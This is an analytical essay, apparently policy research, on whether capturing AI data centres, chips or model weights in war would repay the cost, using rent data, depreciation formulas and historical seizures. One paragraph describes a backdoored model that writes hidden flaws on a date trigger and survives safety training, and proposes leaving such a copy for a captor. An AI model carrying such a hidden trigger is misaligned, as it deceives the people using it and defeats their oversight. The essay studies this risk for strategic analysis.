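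Owners replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life it assumed for some servers in its accounts from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta raised its own figure to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the true life was two or three years and that the big technology companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

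Rents are a better guide to what a captor would get, because they reflect what someone will pay to use a chip now. IntuitionLabs reports that short-term rents for an H100 fell 57%, from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, or about 30% a year. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so an old chip earns less even if it runs as well as when it was new.

The shortage of 2026 interrupted the decline. SemiAnalysis found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and others committed to renting H100s through 2028. AI companies wanted more computing power than new chips could provide, and the price of ordinary server memory had risen about fivefold in a year, which made new servers expensive.

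By August, customers were paying these typical rates without a long contract, according to Akash Network, a marketplace for computing:

| Chip | Year it came on the market | Rent per hour | Share of B300 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | $3.38 | 42% |
| H200 | 2024 | $4.47 | 56% |
| B200 | 2024–25 | $6.22 | 78% |
| B300 | 2025 | $7.98 | 100% |

An H100 still earned more than 40% of what a chip three years newer did. Burry's estimate of two or three years therefore looks too short while chips are scarce, though it could be right if supply catches up with demand. A state under export controls might also value a captured chip well above its market rent.

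### A one-gigawatt example

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The example uses $50 billion, which may be low because memory prices have since risen.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with new chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a site ten times as large would earn about $24 billion a year, or $5.70 an hour for each of its 480,000 chips. This hourly rate is plausible because large customers on long contracts pay less than the $7.98 in the table. Electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in their model, so $2 billion a year should cover power, maintenance and staff. That leaves $22 billion in the first year.

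The other assumptions are that the chips last five years, that rents fall 30% a year, and that income after the first year is discounted by 10% a year. Rent in the second year is $16.8 billion, or $14.8 billion after running costs, and the same method gives the income for later years. On these assumptions the new site is worth $51 billion, close to what it cost.

Suppose that 80% of the data centre's original chips survive, but the captor can power only 60% of the original number. With worse software and a damaged network, it gets two thirds as much work from each running chip as the owner did. The captor's usable share is then 0.6 × 2/3, or 40%. The spare 20% of chips would replace failures for more than three years, even at the 9% annual failure rate from Meta's training run.

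The table shows the value of the remaining years if the captor gets the site running immediately or after one, two or three years. The right-hand columns assume that the shortage continues and rents don't fall.

| Delay before the site runs again | Full value, rents falling | Captor's 40% | Full value, rents steady | Captor's 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $51 billion | $20 billion | $92 billion | $37 billion |
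| One year | $32 billion | $13 billion | $77 billion | $31 billion |
| Two years | $19 billion | $7 billion | $60 billion | $24 billion |
| Three years | $10 billion | $4 billion | $42 billion | $17 billion |

A delay costs a captor far more than it costs a company building a new site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that opening a year late costs an owner about 5.5% of the site's lifetime value, partly because the chips usually arrive at the end of construction and are still new when the site opens. A captor that loses a year loses nearly 40% of the value if rents are falling, because its chips are already ageing.

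Even the best-case figure in the table is small compared with the cost of a major war. China might lose $2.2 trillion in the first year of a war over Taiwan. To recover that, it would need to capture about 110 such campuses, brand new and ready to run, each worth $20 billion. The comparison is less one-sided for a state that is already at war and whose forces reach a campus as they advance, because only the extra cost of taking and holding the site then counts.

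#### Running the site or removing the chips

The captor could also take the chips home, where they would be safer from attack. A full rack of GB300s weighs about 1.4 tonnes, and the site's racks weigh over 9,000 tonnes in total. Moving them would take hundreds of lorries and a secure road. Older H100 servers are easier to move, since each holds eight chips, weighs about 130 kilograms and can often run on air cooling.

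Suppose 75% of the chips survive the journey and the captor has empty halls with enough power for all of them. If it again gets two thirds of the former work from each chip, the usable share is 50%. Chips that start working after a year would yield about $16 billion, which is less than the $20 billion from running the site immediately but more than the $13 billion from restarting it in place after the same delay.

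Removal is therefore attractive mainly to a state that already has spare halls and electricity. Building new halls takes about 22 months from approval to the first running chips in the UAE, the fastest of the ten countries in the study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and 42 months in Germany. After two years, the removed chips would yield only about $9 billion if rents were falling. A one-gigawatt campus costs roughly $15 billion apart from Nvidia's equipment, so new halls could cost more than the chips would yield, although the state could reuse the halls for later chips.

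### Machines that need fewer people

The best argument for the value of a captured data centre is that chips, unlike workers, can't strike, emigrate or pretend that a problem is harder than it is. The occupiers Liberman studied had to frighten millions of people into working, and Brooks doubted that fear could get good work out of engineers. If AI does the engineers' work, an occupier may not need their cooperation.

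A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

**Share of former output = (1 − h) + h × c**

Here *h* is the share of the work that only the conquered people can do, and *c* is the fraction of that work the occupier can get them to do. If they must do 80% of the work and the occupier can get them to do half of their share, output falls to 60% of its former level. If automation reduces their share to 10%, output rises to 95%, even though they cooperate no more than before.

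Automation could eventually make conquering whole countries more profitable. An occupier today gains little from an advanced economy if its best people leave, but an occupier that captured automated laboratories and factories, and the computing to run them, might keep most of their output. The conquered population would also lose one of its main protections, because refusing to work does less harm to an occupier that barely needs workers.

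Automation changes less for data centres than one might expect, because they already need very few people. Meta expects its Hyperion campus to employ about 500 once it is running, whereas TSMC has more than 80,000 employees. A captor could bring 500 technicians of its own. In the one-gigawatt example, most of the lost output comes from power shortages and damage to the equipment and network, and more capable AI would not supply replacements for hardware such as transformers.

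Defenders can also automate their sabotage. At present someone may have to stay behind to wipe the servers or drain the coolant, and they might lose their nerve or put it off in the hope that the invaders never come. Software could instead do these things whenever it loses contact with the owner. But an ordinary network fault could also trigger it and destroy a campus worth $50 billion, so owners might prefer to lock the machines reversibly.

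Automation could matter more for a captured fab, because if AI could find the causes of tiny defects, the engineers could no longer ruin production unnoticed. The fab would still need foreign parts and chemicals.

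## What captured model weights would deliver

A captured data centre does no useful work until someone loads a model onto its chips. Anyone can download a good model for free, so weights found on the site are valuable only insofar as they improve on the free models. If the developer already sells access to the model, the advantage is modest and lasts a few months. A model that its developer had kept secret could be worth far more, but it would also be the hardest to capture.

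### Copying and erasing a model

Model weights are expensive to produce, but copying them costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, shows how small the files can be. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, in a 4-bit format. That comes to 1.4 terabytes, though the published file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The file would fit on a single consumer drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in about 20 minutes.

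A model's owner can keep using it after someone else takes a copy. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the files online. Meta lost control over who used LLaMA, but its own copy worked as before. A developer that sells access to its model would lose more, because whoever took the copy could sell access for less.

The owner can also make its stored copy useless before troops arrive by deleting the encryption keys or keeping them at another site. The chips need a decrypted copy to run the model, but they hold it in memory that goes blank within seconds of losing power. An attack that cut the electricity, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres did, would therefore wipe that copy. Soldiers would have to reach the machines while they were still running and bring someone who knew how to extract the weights.

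An owner has little reason to hesitate before deleting weights, since it can restore them from a backup. Automatically deleting weights is also much less risky than automatically sabotaging the chips, because a false alarm would only take the model offline for some hours.

These protections are weaker for a popular model that runs in dozens of data centres, some of them abroad. Every site holds a copy, and an attacker needs only one site with a careless operator. A secret model might run at just a few sites, which are easier to guard.

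### The chips needed to run a large model

Kimi K3 consists mostly of 896 "experts", or blocks of parameters, and uses only 16 of them for each small piece of text, so about 104 billion parameters are active at once. But the next piece may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay in the chips' memory.

vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a free program, specifies at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines for heavy use. Eight GB300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and some working space. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes, so a captor would need 20 of them just to hold the file. For serving many users, Tom's Hardware reports, the browser maker Mozilla assumes 64 or more chips. Renting 64 at $7.98 an hour, the typical August price for the similar B300, would cost about $4.5 million a year.

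A small state could afford that, but it would get only as much work from the model as 64 chips can do. China has enough chips to run thousands of copies. Its difficulty is that they are already busy running other models, so captured weights would mainly let it do better work with the same chips. Their value is roughly:

**Value of the captor's computing per year × improvement over the best available model × years until that model catches up**

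China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI is right that 660,000 smuggled ones made up a third of the total. At the August rent of $3.38 an hour each, their computing is worth about $59 billion a year. Suppose a captured model made all of that computing 20% more valuable (an invented figure) until a free model caught up four months later. China would gain about $4 billion. If it needed two of those months to get the model running, it would gain $2 billion, or about a thousandth of what it might lose in the first year of a war over Taiwan.

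### How quickly weights fall behind

Stored weights don't wear out, but newer models overtake them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long this takes. For each major open-weight release, he looked for the first publicly sold proprietary model to score at least as well on a common index, and counted the days between the two releases.

Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. A state that seized Fable 5.1's weights on its release day would have had about nine weeks before a comparable model was free to download. Other lags ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

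Other studies use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
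|---|---|
| Raschka, several flagship releases | roughly 2–6 months |
| Epoch AI's average, as cited by Mozilla | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, secret questions | 8–10 months |

The last estimate is probably the best guide to practical use, though it may be older than some of the others. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. The commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks this happened with Kimi K3 and guesses that the model was about six months behind. But the gap seems to be closing. The UK institute put it at six to ten months for most of 2025.

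The lag can also vary widely between skills. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome, reproduces Moonshot's own comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi led by 65.7 to 58.2 on a general test of computer tasks but trailed by 38.1 to 68.1 on a similar test of scientific work. A state that wanted a model for research could therefore gain more from captured weights than the average lag implies.

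The owner also keeps releasing newer models. According to Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 had replaced it at the top of the index by early December, 93 days later. If a campaign lasted three months, the captor would probably end up with its rival's previous model.

#### The falling cost of training an equivalent

A captured file also saves its captor the computing needed to train a similar model, but that saving shrinks as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and related it to training compute:

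**C = k × log F + b**

*C* is the model's capability, *F* is the compute used to train it, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. When *b* rises by *Δb* in a year, the compute developers need to reach the same *C* falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central estimates are 0.168 for *k* and 0.297 for *Δb*, so the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

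If a model took $600 million worth of computing to train, an equally capable one would take about $330 million worth four months later and $100 million worth after a year. These figures are very uncertain, because Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the computing needed falls from only three families of Meta's models. Their results ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction each year. At the low end, captured weights would keep most of their value as a substitute for training, but only until somebody published an equally good model.

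### What the captor would still lack

Whoever has a model's weights can run the model and train it further. ITHome reports that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 a large additional round of training. A state that seized a rival's weights could do the same, but it would not have the data, code and experimental records that the rival uses to build its next model from scratch.

The owners of open-weight models also withhold most of this. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Nvidia offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its website, but lists the size of the model's training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed.

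Running an unfamiliar model also takes skill. According to the vLLM guide to Kimi K3, the model needs a special version of vLLM and a recent Nvidia driver, and one wrong setting on AMD's chips can corrupt its output without producing an error message. With an open-weight model, engineers around the world find such problems and publish the fixes. The captor's engineers would have to find the problems alone, perhaps while adapting a model built for Google's chips to run on Huawei's.

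The captor might not be able to trust the model either. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. An owner that feared capture could train a copy in the same way and leave it for the captor to find. The captor could still use it for work that is easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, but using it to write software for a weapon would be risky.

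### Free downloads, distillation and spying

A state that only wants a good model can download one. The best free models are mostly Chinese, so China would keep access to them even if Moonshot and its competitors stopped publishing weights.

A state can get closer to the frontier through distillation, which requires only an account with the developer and a large number of questions. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with its models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later Anthropic report attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of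 Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

US government agencies have made similar accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. It alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

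Observers disagree about how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' advisory measures how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. Zvi thinks it explains part of Kimi K3's ability but nowhere near all of it, since the model is also much larger than earlier open ones. If distillation accounts for most of the Chinese models' ability and American developers learn to block it, open-weight models will fall further behind and a seized frontier model will stay valuable for longer.

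Distillation is cheap. Even at a dollar each, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would have cost $23 million. But distillation copies only some of a model's abilities, and the developer can close accounts or alter the model's answers. A state with the weights could query the model without restriction. It could also see the probability the model gave to every possible next word, which makes distillation more efficient.

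A state could get the same weights file by hacking or by bribing an employee as it could by sending an army. Spies can also take documents that explain how to train and run models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China.

A stolen design helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb, but the country still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, just as a state with stolen weights still needs chips. Spies gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and they tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians often estimate that the spies saved them a year or two.

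### What seized German knowledge was worth

An army that occupies an AI developer's offices can take more than a spy can, including the developer's records and staff. The best evidence of what these are worth comes from German industry after the two world wars.

During the First World War, the United States seized patents that German companies held in America. It sold several thousand chemical patents to a new body, the Chemical Foundation, which licensed them to American firms. *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), by the economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena, compares narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms received licences with similar fields in which they did not, before and after 1919. American inventors went on to patent about 20% more in the licensed fields than they otherwise would have.

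So seized knowledge can have lasting value, but the conditions in this case favoured the seizure. The government took the patents by legal order on its own territory, during a war it was fighting for other reasons. The effect also took years to build up. That delay matters little in dye-making, but a model that is out of date in six months would lose its value before a similar effect could develop. More patents also do not necessarily lead to more profit.

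The patents often weren't enough to make the product. In 1918 the American company Sterling paid about $5.3 million at auction for the seized American business of the German drug maker Bayer. It then found it could not make many of Bayer's drugs because the German staff who knew the processes had gone. In 1923 Sterling agreed to give Bayer half the profits of its prescription-drug subsidiary in return for manufacturing expertise. The chemical company DuPont also needed German expertise, and hired chemists away from German dye firms to get it.

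The victors of the Second World War sought German specialists from the start. The United States brought in about 1,600 scientists and engineers in the years after the war, among them the rocket designer Wernher von Braun. The Soviet Union put more than 2,000 specialists on trains in October 1946, most of them in a single day. Investigators from the Western allies also copied an enormous number of documents from German companies. The historian John Gimbel considered $10 billion a plausible estimate of the value of everything Britain and the United States took, though most of it never had a market price. In *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), Douglas O'Reagan finds that the documents disappointed many of the companies that tried to use them, because much of the skill was in the heads of the people who had done the work.

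The Soviet Union got only limited use out of the German rocket engineers it took by force. They helped it assemble and launch captured V-2 rockets in 1947 and build its own copy the next year, but the Soviet authorities kept them away from the most secret work and sent most of them home in the 1950s. A state that captured AI researchers would also have trouble trusting them, and it would have less time to use what they knew, which would be out of date within a year or two.

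Unlike a patent, model weights work without any explanation. A captor that only wants to run the model needs far less help than Sterling did. To build a successor, it would need outside experts, much as Sterling did, unless the captured model is good enough at AI research to replace them.

### An unreleased model that speeds up research

The best argument for seizing weights is that a developer may have a secret model. Developers finish and use models before selling them, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Lags between public models are therefore weak evidence of how much a state could gain from a secret one.

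Free models are already fairly close to the best public models at AI research. PostTrainBench tests how well one model can improve another by training it, and Moonshot reports scores of 36.6 for its free model Kimi K3 and 41.4 for Claude Fable 5. A state that seized Fable 5 would therefore gain little research ability. A large gain would require a much better model.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times faster, and the next makes it ten times faster. A rival without the second model would fall nine months further behind every month, measured at the ordinary pace of research. If the rival captured the weights, had them running after one month, and could then also do research ten times as fast, the gap would stop growing at nine months. Without the weights,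 the rival would be 54 months behind after half a year.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect even more from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They think a country that alone possessed it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. But a state that captured a copy could at best match the original owner, which would still have the model.

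It would probably not get even that far, because researchers test new ideas by training models, which takes many chips, and a captor with fewer chips can run fewer tests. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves argue that power will depend on how many chips a country has as well as on how good its AI is. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, so the same weights would speed up Chinese research much less than American research. Faster research would also make the captured weights outdated sooner. If progress ran at ten times its present pace, a four-month campaign would leave the captor with a model as outdated as a 40-month-old model is today.

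The financial gain would be large but smaller than the cost of a major war. If an unreleased model made China's $59 billion worth of computing ten times as valuable for a year, the gain would be about $530 billion, less than a quarter of the $2.2 trillion China might lose over Taiwan. But this estimate is based on market rents, so it excludes the model's military uses, which a government might value above everything else.

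#### When a state would need force to get it

Force would be the sensible way to obtain weights only if all of these were true:

- The model is far better than anything the state can download, distil or train for itself.
- Its spies cannot copy the file.
- Its soldiers can reach a running copy before anyone cuts the power or deletes the keys.
- It has enough chips to use the model on a large scale.
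- The model's lead will outlast both the attack and the work of getting the model running.

Soldiers are unlikely to obtain weights that spies could not, because a developer careful enough to keep out hackers and watch its own staff would probably also encrypt the weights and practise deleting them. The main exception is a site with no connection to the outside world, which hackers can't reach but soldiers might enter by surprise.

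A small raid would be a better way to capture weights than an invasion, because the raiders could carry them out on a pocket-sized drive and would not have to hold the site. A raid would also cost far less and take hours instead of months, so the model would still be new. But most sites worth raiding are in the United States or China, so the attacker would be provoking a nuclear power that still had a copy of the model and knew what the raiders had taken.

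## How long the war lasts and how fast the prize loses value

A raid may take hours, but most invasions take months or years, and AI chips and models lose value throughout. The First World War lasted more than four years, although many officials and economists had thought that a war between industrial countries would have to be short because nobody could afford a long one. If such wars were short, a state that captured a data centre could expect to use it while the chips were still fairly new.

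### What Angell and Bloch predicted

Later writers often count Angell among those who expected a short war. The military historian John Keegan, in *The First World War* (1999), says Angell showed that the damage to credit would either prevent a war or soon end it.

Neither the synopsis of *The Great Illusion* nor the chapter that states its economic argument says how long a war would last. Angell comes closest when he writes that if a German invasion ruined credit in both Britain and Germany, Germany could restore its own only by ending the chaos in Britain. But he is describing the pressure on a victor to leave property alone after the fighting. In a 1911 newspaper article that he later reprinted, Angell also denied that a war would necessarily "ruin" both sides, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bankruptcy would force an early peace.

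Wyne (2014), in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*, repeats a claim that in 1914 Angell announced there would never be another war between European powers. If Angell did say this, he was badly wrong and contradicted his own letter from the year before. But the remark doesn't address how long a war would last.

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, predicted a long war. In an 1899 interview about his six-volume study, *The Future of War*, he argued that modern rifles had made attacking so deadly that armies would dig in and stay there. He cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed 300 yards of open ground. A well-defended fortress would take at least 120 days to capture, and every frontier had lines of them. He also cited the Prussian commander Helmuth von Moltke's view that a decisive result would take at least two years.

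Bloch expected money and food to decide the war, but only after a long stalemate. He estimated that five powers would field about ten million men at eight shillings a day each, or roughly £1,460 million a year, more than all of Europe's wars between 1815 and 1878 had cost. Governments would turn to forced loans and paper money, and hungry cities would revolt. He called such a war "impossible" because he thought no state could win one without destroying itself.

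Bloch was right about the trenches and the length of the war, but he underestimated how much money governments could raise. He expected the five powers to spend £4 million a day on their troops, and by 1917 Britain alone was spending about £7 million a day. Russia was the first great power to collapse, partly because its railways could not bring enough food to the cities. Bloch had thought it could hold out best because it exported grain.

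### Why credit did not run out

The short-war argument is easier to find in other people's work. Alfred von Schlieffen, the general who shaped Germany's plan to defeat France quickly, wrote in 1909 that a country that depended on trade and industry could not fight a long war, because keeping millions of men in the field would cost billions. According to the writer David Garnett, the economist John Maynard Keynes said early in the First World War that it could hardly last much more than a year, because by then the countries fighting it would have used up the wealth they could use for military purposes.

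This reasoning treats the money for a war as a stock that runs down. A government at war mostly needs things that its people are still producing, such as shells, boots and food. It can obtain them for as long as its people make them and accept its money. After the panic of 1914, the main powers paid for the war roughly like this:

1. They stopped exchanging notes for gold, so a rush for gold could no longer empty the central bank.
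2. They sold short-term debt to the central bank and other banks, and paid soldiers and factories with the proceeds.
3. They restricted imports, investment abroad and civilian production, which left people with money and little to spend it on.
4. They sold war bonds to those people, used the money to repay some of the short-term debt, and began again.

Germany raised nearly 100 billion marks through nine war loans. Britain taxed more heavily, raising its standard rate of income tax from about 6% to 30%, but its national debt still grew from about £650 million to more than £7 billion. Inflation also covered part of the war's cost by reducing the value of wages and savings.

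Angell and his critics had compared credit to the nerves of a body, which suggests that serious damage would be crippling. Jones compared it instead to the machinery that drives a factory, and wrote that in 1914 it "broke down, but it was not beyond repair". The war went on for four years after that breakdown, which supports Jones's comparison.

Foreign credit came much closer to running out. In October 1916 the British Treasury was spending about £5 million a day on the war and had to find £2 million of it in North America, where nobody had to accept British money. It had nearly run out of ways to pay by the spring of 1917, when the United States entered the war and began lending directly to the Allies. A modern attacker could likewise pay its own soldiers for years and still run short of foreign currency for parts and fuel.

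The war therefore disproved the claim that industrial countries can't fight for long, but it did not show that such wars are profitable. In 1921 Angell argued that the winners had less bread than before and had to help feed an enemy who used to feed himself. The Spectator (1933) recalled that his supporters had seemed discredited when bank balances survived the outbreak of war, but it now considered nearly everything he had said a truism. That verdict came during the Depression, which also had causes other than the war, so it is weaker evidence than the war debts. If anything, a long war makes Angell's conclusion more likely, because the attacker bears several years of costs for the same prize.

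### What a delay does to the prize

With AI assets, the prize doesn't stay the same. A simple formula gives its value when the captor first gets to use it:

**Value at first use = starting value × (1 − yearly loss)^(years of delay)**

Suppose, for illustration, that an oil field loses 5% of its value a year and a stock of AI chips loses 35%. After three years, the oil field would keep about 86% of its value (0.95³) and the chips about 27% (0.65³).

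The table repeats the calculation with measured rates. The 25% for Nvidia's H100 is the yearly loss that would leave it earning 42% as much as a chip three years newer. The 83% for model weights comes from Ho and colleagues' estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls sixfold each year.

| Asset | Yearly loss | Left after one month | Left after one year | Left after three years |
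|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field (illustrative) | 5% | 99.6% | 95% | 86% |
| Chips (illustrative) | 35% | 96% | 65% | 27% |
| H100, from the fall in rents | 30% | 97% | 70% | 34% |
| H100, compared with a newer chip | 25% | 98% | 75% | 42% |
| Weights, as a substitute for training | 83% | 86% | 17% | 0.5% |

Chips lose value more slowly at the measured rates than at the illustrative one, but even the slowest measured rate leaves less than half their value after three years. The formula overstates their remaining value because it accounts for what they can earn in a year but not for how many years they have left. In the one-gigawatt example, where the chips last five years, a three-year delay leaves a fifth of the site's original value.

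Meanwhile, the attacker is paying for the war. Suppose an oil field and a stock of chips would each be worth $20 billion to the attacker on the first day, and fighting costs $5 billion a year. At the illustrative rates, the war will have cost more than the chips are worth after about 22 months, and more than the oil field is worth after about three years and four months.

The delay before a captor can use a seized data centre can be shorter or longer than the war. If the front moves past the data centre in the first month, the captor can start using it while the fighting goes on elsewhere, as Germany used Belgian and French factories. The delay can outlast the fighting because it includes repairs, as at Amazon's damaged sites in Bahrain, and the time it takes to find staff, power and software.

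#### When old chips stop losing value

A war could slow the fall in value. Chips become obsolete because better ones replace them, and a war over Taiwan would probably cut off most of the supply of better ones. Old chips might then hold their value or even gain, as old cargo ships did in the First World War, when submarines were sinking ships faster than yards could replace them. If so, the yearly loss in the formula would fall towards zero, and wear and tear would limit how long the chips kept their value.

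This weakens the argument from ageing, but only for chips, and only in a war that cuts off chip production. Seized weights would still lose value, because developers can keep improving models on the chips they already have. The rise in the value of chips is also a weak reason to start a war, because every other owner of chips would gain from it without fighting, and the United States owns far more of them than anyone else.

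### The time an occupation needs to repay

A captor of AI assets can't make up for a late start by staying longer. Jones conceded that a conquest might repay even a very expensive war if the conqueror took a long enough view, say a century, because the yearly gain would only have to exceed the interest on the war's cost. He didn't think any government was entitled to plan so far ahead, but the arithmetic is sound for land or a port. If a war cost $100 billion and the interest rate were 4% a year, a territory that brought in more than $4 billion a year forever would eventually cover the cost.

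Chips can't do this, because their income shrinks. If it falls by the same percentage every year, then even without discounting:

**All future income = first year's income ÷ yearly loss**

An oil field whose income falls 5% a year earns 20 times its first year's income in total, while chips whose income falls 35% a year earn less than three times theirs, however long the occupation lasts. Chips that earned $4 billion in the first year would earn only about $11 billion in total. To recover $100 billion, they would have to earn $35 billion in the captor's first year of using them. If the captor reached them three years into the war, they would have to have been earning about $127 billion a year when it began, nearly six times what a new one-gigawatt campus earns at full output.

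An occupier of a data centre has to earn most of its return in the first two or three years, whereas Japan meant to wait decades for its return in Manchuria. Those first years are also when repairs, sabotage and resistance are likely to be worst. The occupier could fill the buildings with newer chips, but it would need a supplier, and those chips would work just as well at home.

Germany did begin collecting from France within months of invading, but largely because the campaign was short and French officials stayed at work.

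### How long planners expect wars to last

Governments that start wars have often expected them to end much sooner than they did.

| War | What the attacker expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany against France and Russia, 1914 | Defeat of France in about six weeks | Four years and three months of war |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980 | Victory within weeks | Nearly eight years of war |
| United States against Iraq, 2003 | Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, doubted it would last six months | Baghdad fell in three weeks, but troops stayed until December 2011 |
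| Russia against Ukraine, 2022 | Control of the country in ten days | Still fighting at the end of 2025 |
| Israel against Iran, June 2025 | A campaign of weeks | Twelve days |

The Russian figure comes from a 2022 study for RUSI, a British defence institute, by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues. They found that Russia meant to take over Ukraine in ten days and be ready to annex it by August.

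Iraq's attack on Iran resembles a war for an economic asset, because it began in Khuzestan, the province with most of Iran's oil. Iraqi troops captured the port of Khorramshahr in October 1980 and lost it in May 1982. They never took nearby Abadan, and the fighting wrecked its oil refinery, one of the largest in the world. The oil underground was still there when the war ended in 1988. A stock of chips that lost 35% of its value each year would retain only about 3% of its original value after eight years.

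Israel's June 2025 war with Iran was short partly because Israel wasn't trying to hold anything. It bombed nuclear sites, missiles and commanders, and could stop whenever it judged it had done enough. A state that wants to use what it attacks has to stay, which gives the other side a reason to keep fighting.

These cases are a selection, and some conquests are as quick as Iraq's conquest of Kuwait. Germany beat France in 1940 faster than many of its own generals thought possible. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that about a quarter of wars between states since 1946 ended within a month and another quarter within a year. Those that went on longer lasted more than a decade on average, often as occasional clashes. A planner who expects a war to end within a year may therefore be disastrously wrong about half the time.

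The forecasts of governments that attack are also suspect. Leaders who expect a long war are less likely to start one, so the wars that happen are disproportionately those whose planners were too optimistic. This bias should be worse when the prize loses value quickly, because the attack would then look profitable only to planners who expected a quick victory.

### Taking the assets in a few days

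A state could avoid most of the loss in the chips' value by taking them and leaving before the defender can respond. At a depreciation rate of 35% a year, chips lose less than 1% of their value in a week.

Raiders have captured technology this way before. In February 1942 British paratroopers landed near a German radar station at Bruneval in France, and a radar mechanic who had jumped with them removed the most important parts. They left by sea within hours. In December 1969 Israeli helicopters carried off an entire Soviet-made radar from Egypt, weighing nearly seven tonnes. The two sides were already fighting in both cases, and one radar was enough because the raiders wanted to learn how it worked. One copy of a model's weights would also be enough, but chips are only useful in quantity, and a seven-tonne load would be only about five racks.

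A one-gigawatt campus has about 6,700 racks. If a crew of four technicians can disconnect and load a rack in two hours, a hundred crews working day and night would empty the site in about five and a half days. The cargo would fill nearly 190 large military transport planes carrying 50 tonnes each. Troops would have to hold the site and an airfield throughout, which would be a much larger operation than a raid.

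A smaller haul is more realistic. A tenth of the racks would fit in 19 planes, and the same crews could load them in about 13 hours. If three quarters of those chips survived and were running in the captor's own data halls within a few months, they would be worth roughly $2 billion to it. Buying the same number new would cost about $3.5 billion.

So even a perfect raid would earn about $2 billion, minus the cost of the operation. To make a profit, it would have to:

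- surprise the site before anyone could wreck the racks;
- find empty halls with power and cooling waiting at home;
- provoke a response that cost the attacker less than the chips were worth.

The attacker has the least control over the response, because the victim decides whether a raid becomes a war. Sanctions that cost China even 0.1 per cent of its foreign reserves would wipe out the profit. A raid looks more worthwhile for a state that is already at war with the owner or under heavy sanctions, because it has less to lose.

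A state might instead seize a small territory quickly and keep it. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016. He found that attackers since 1945 have favoured small areas, often without people or garrisons, where a seizure is less likely to lead to war. A large AI campus does not fit this pattern, because its owner has strong reasons to defend it.

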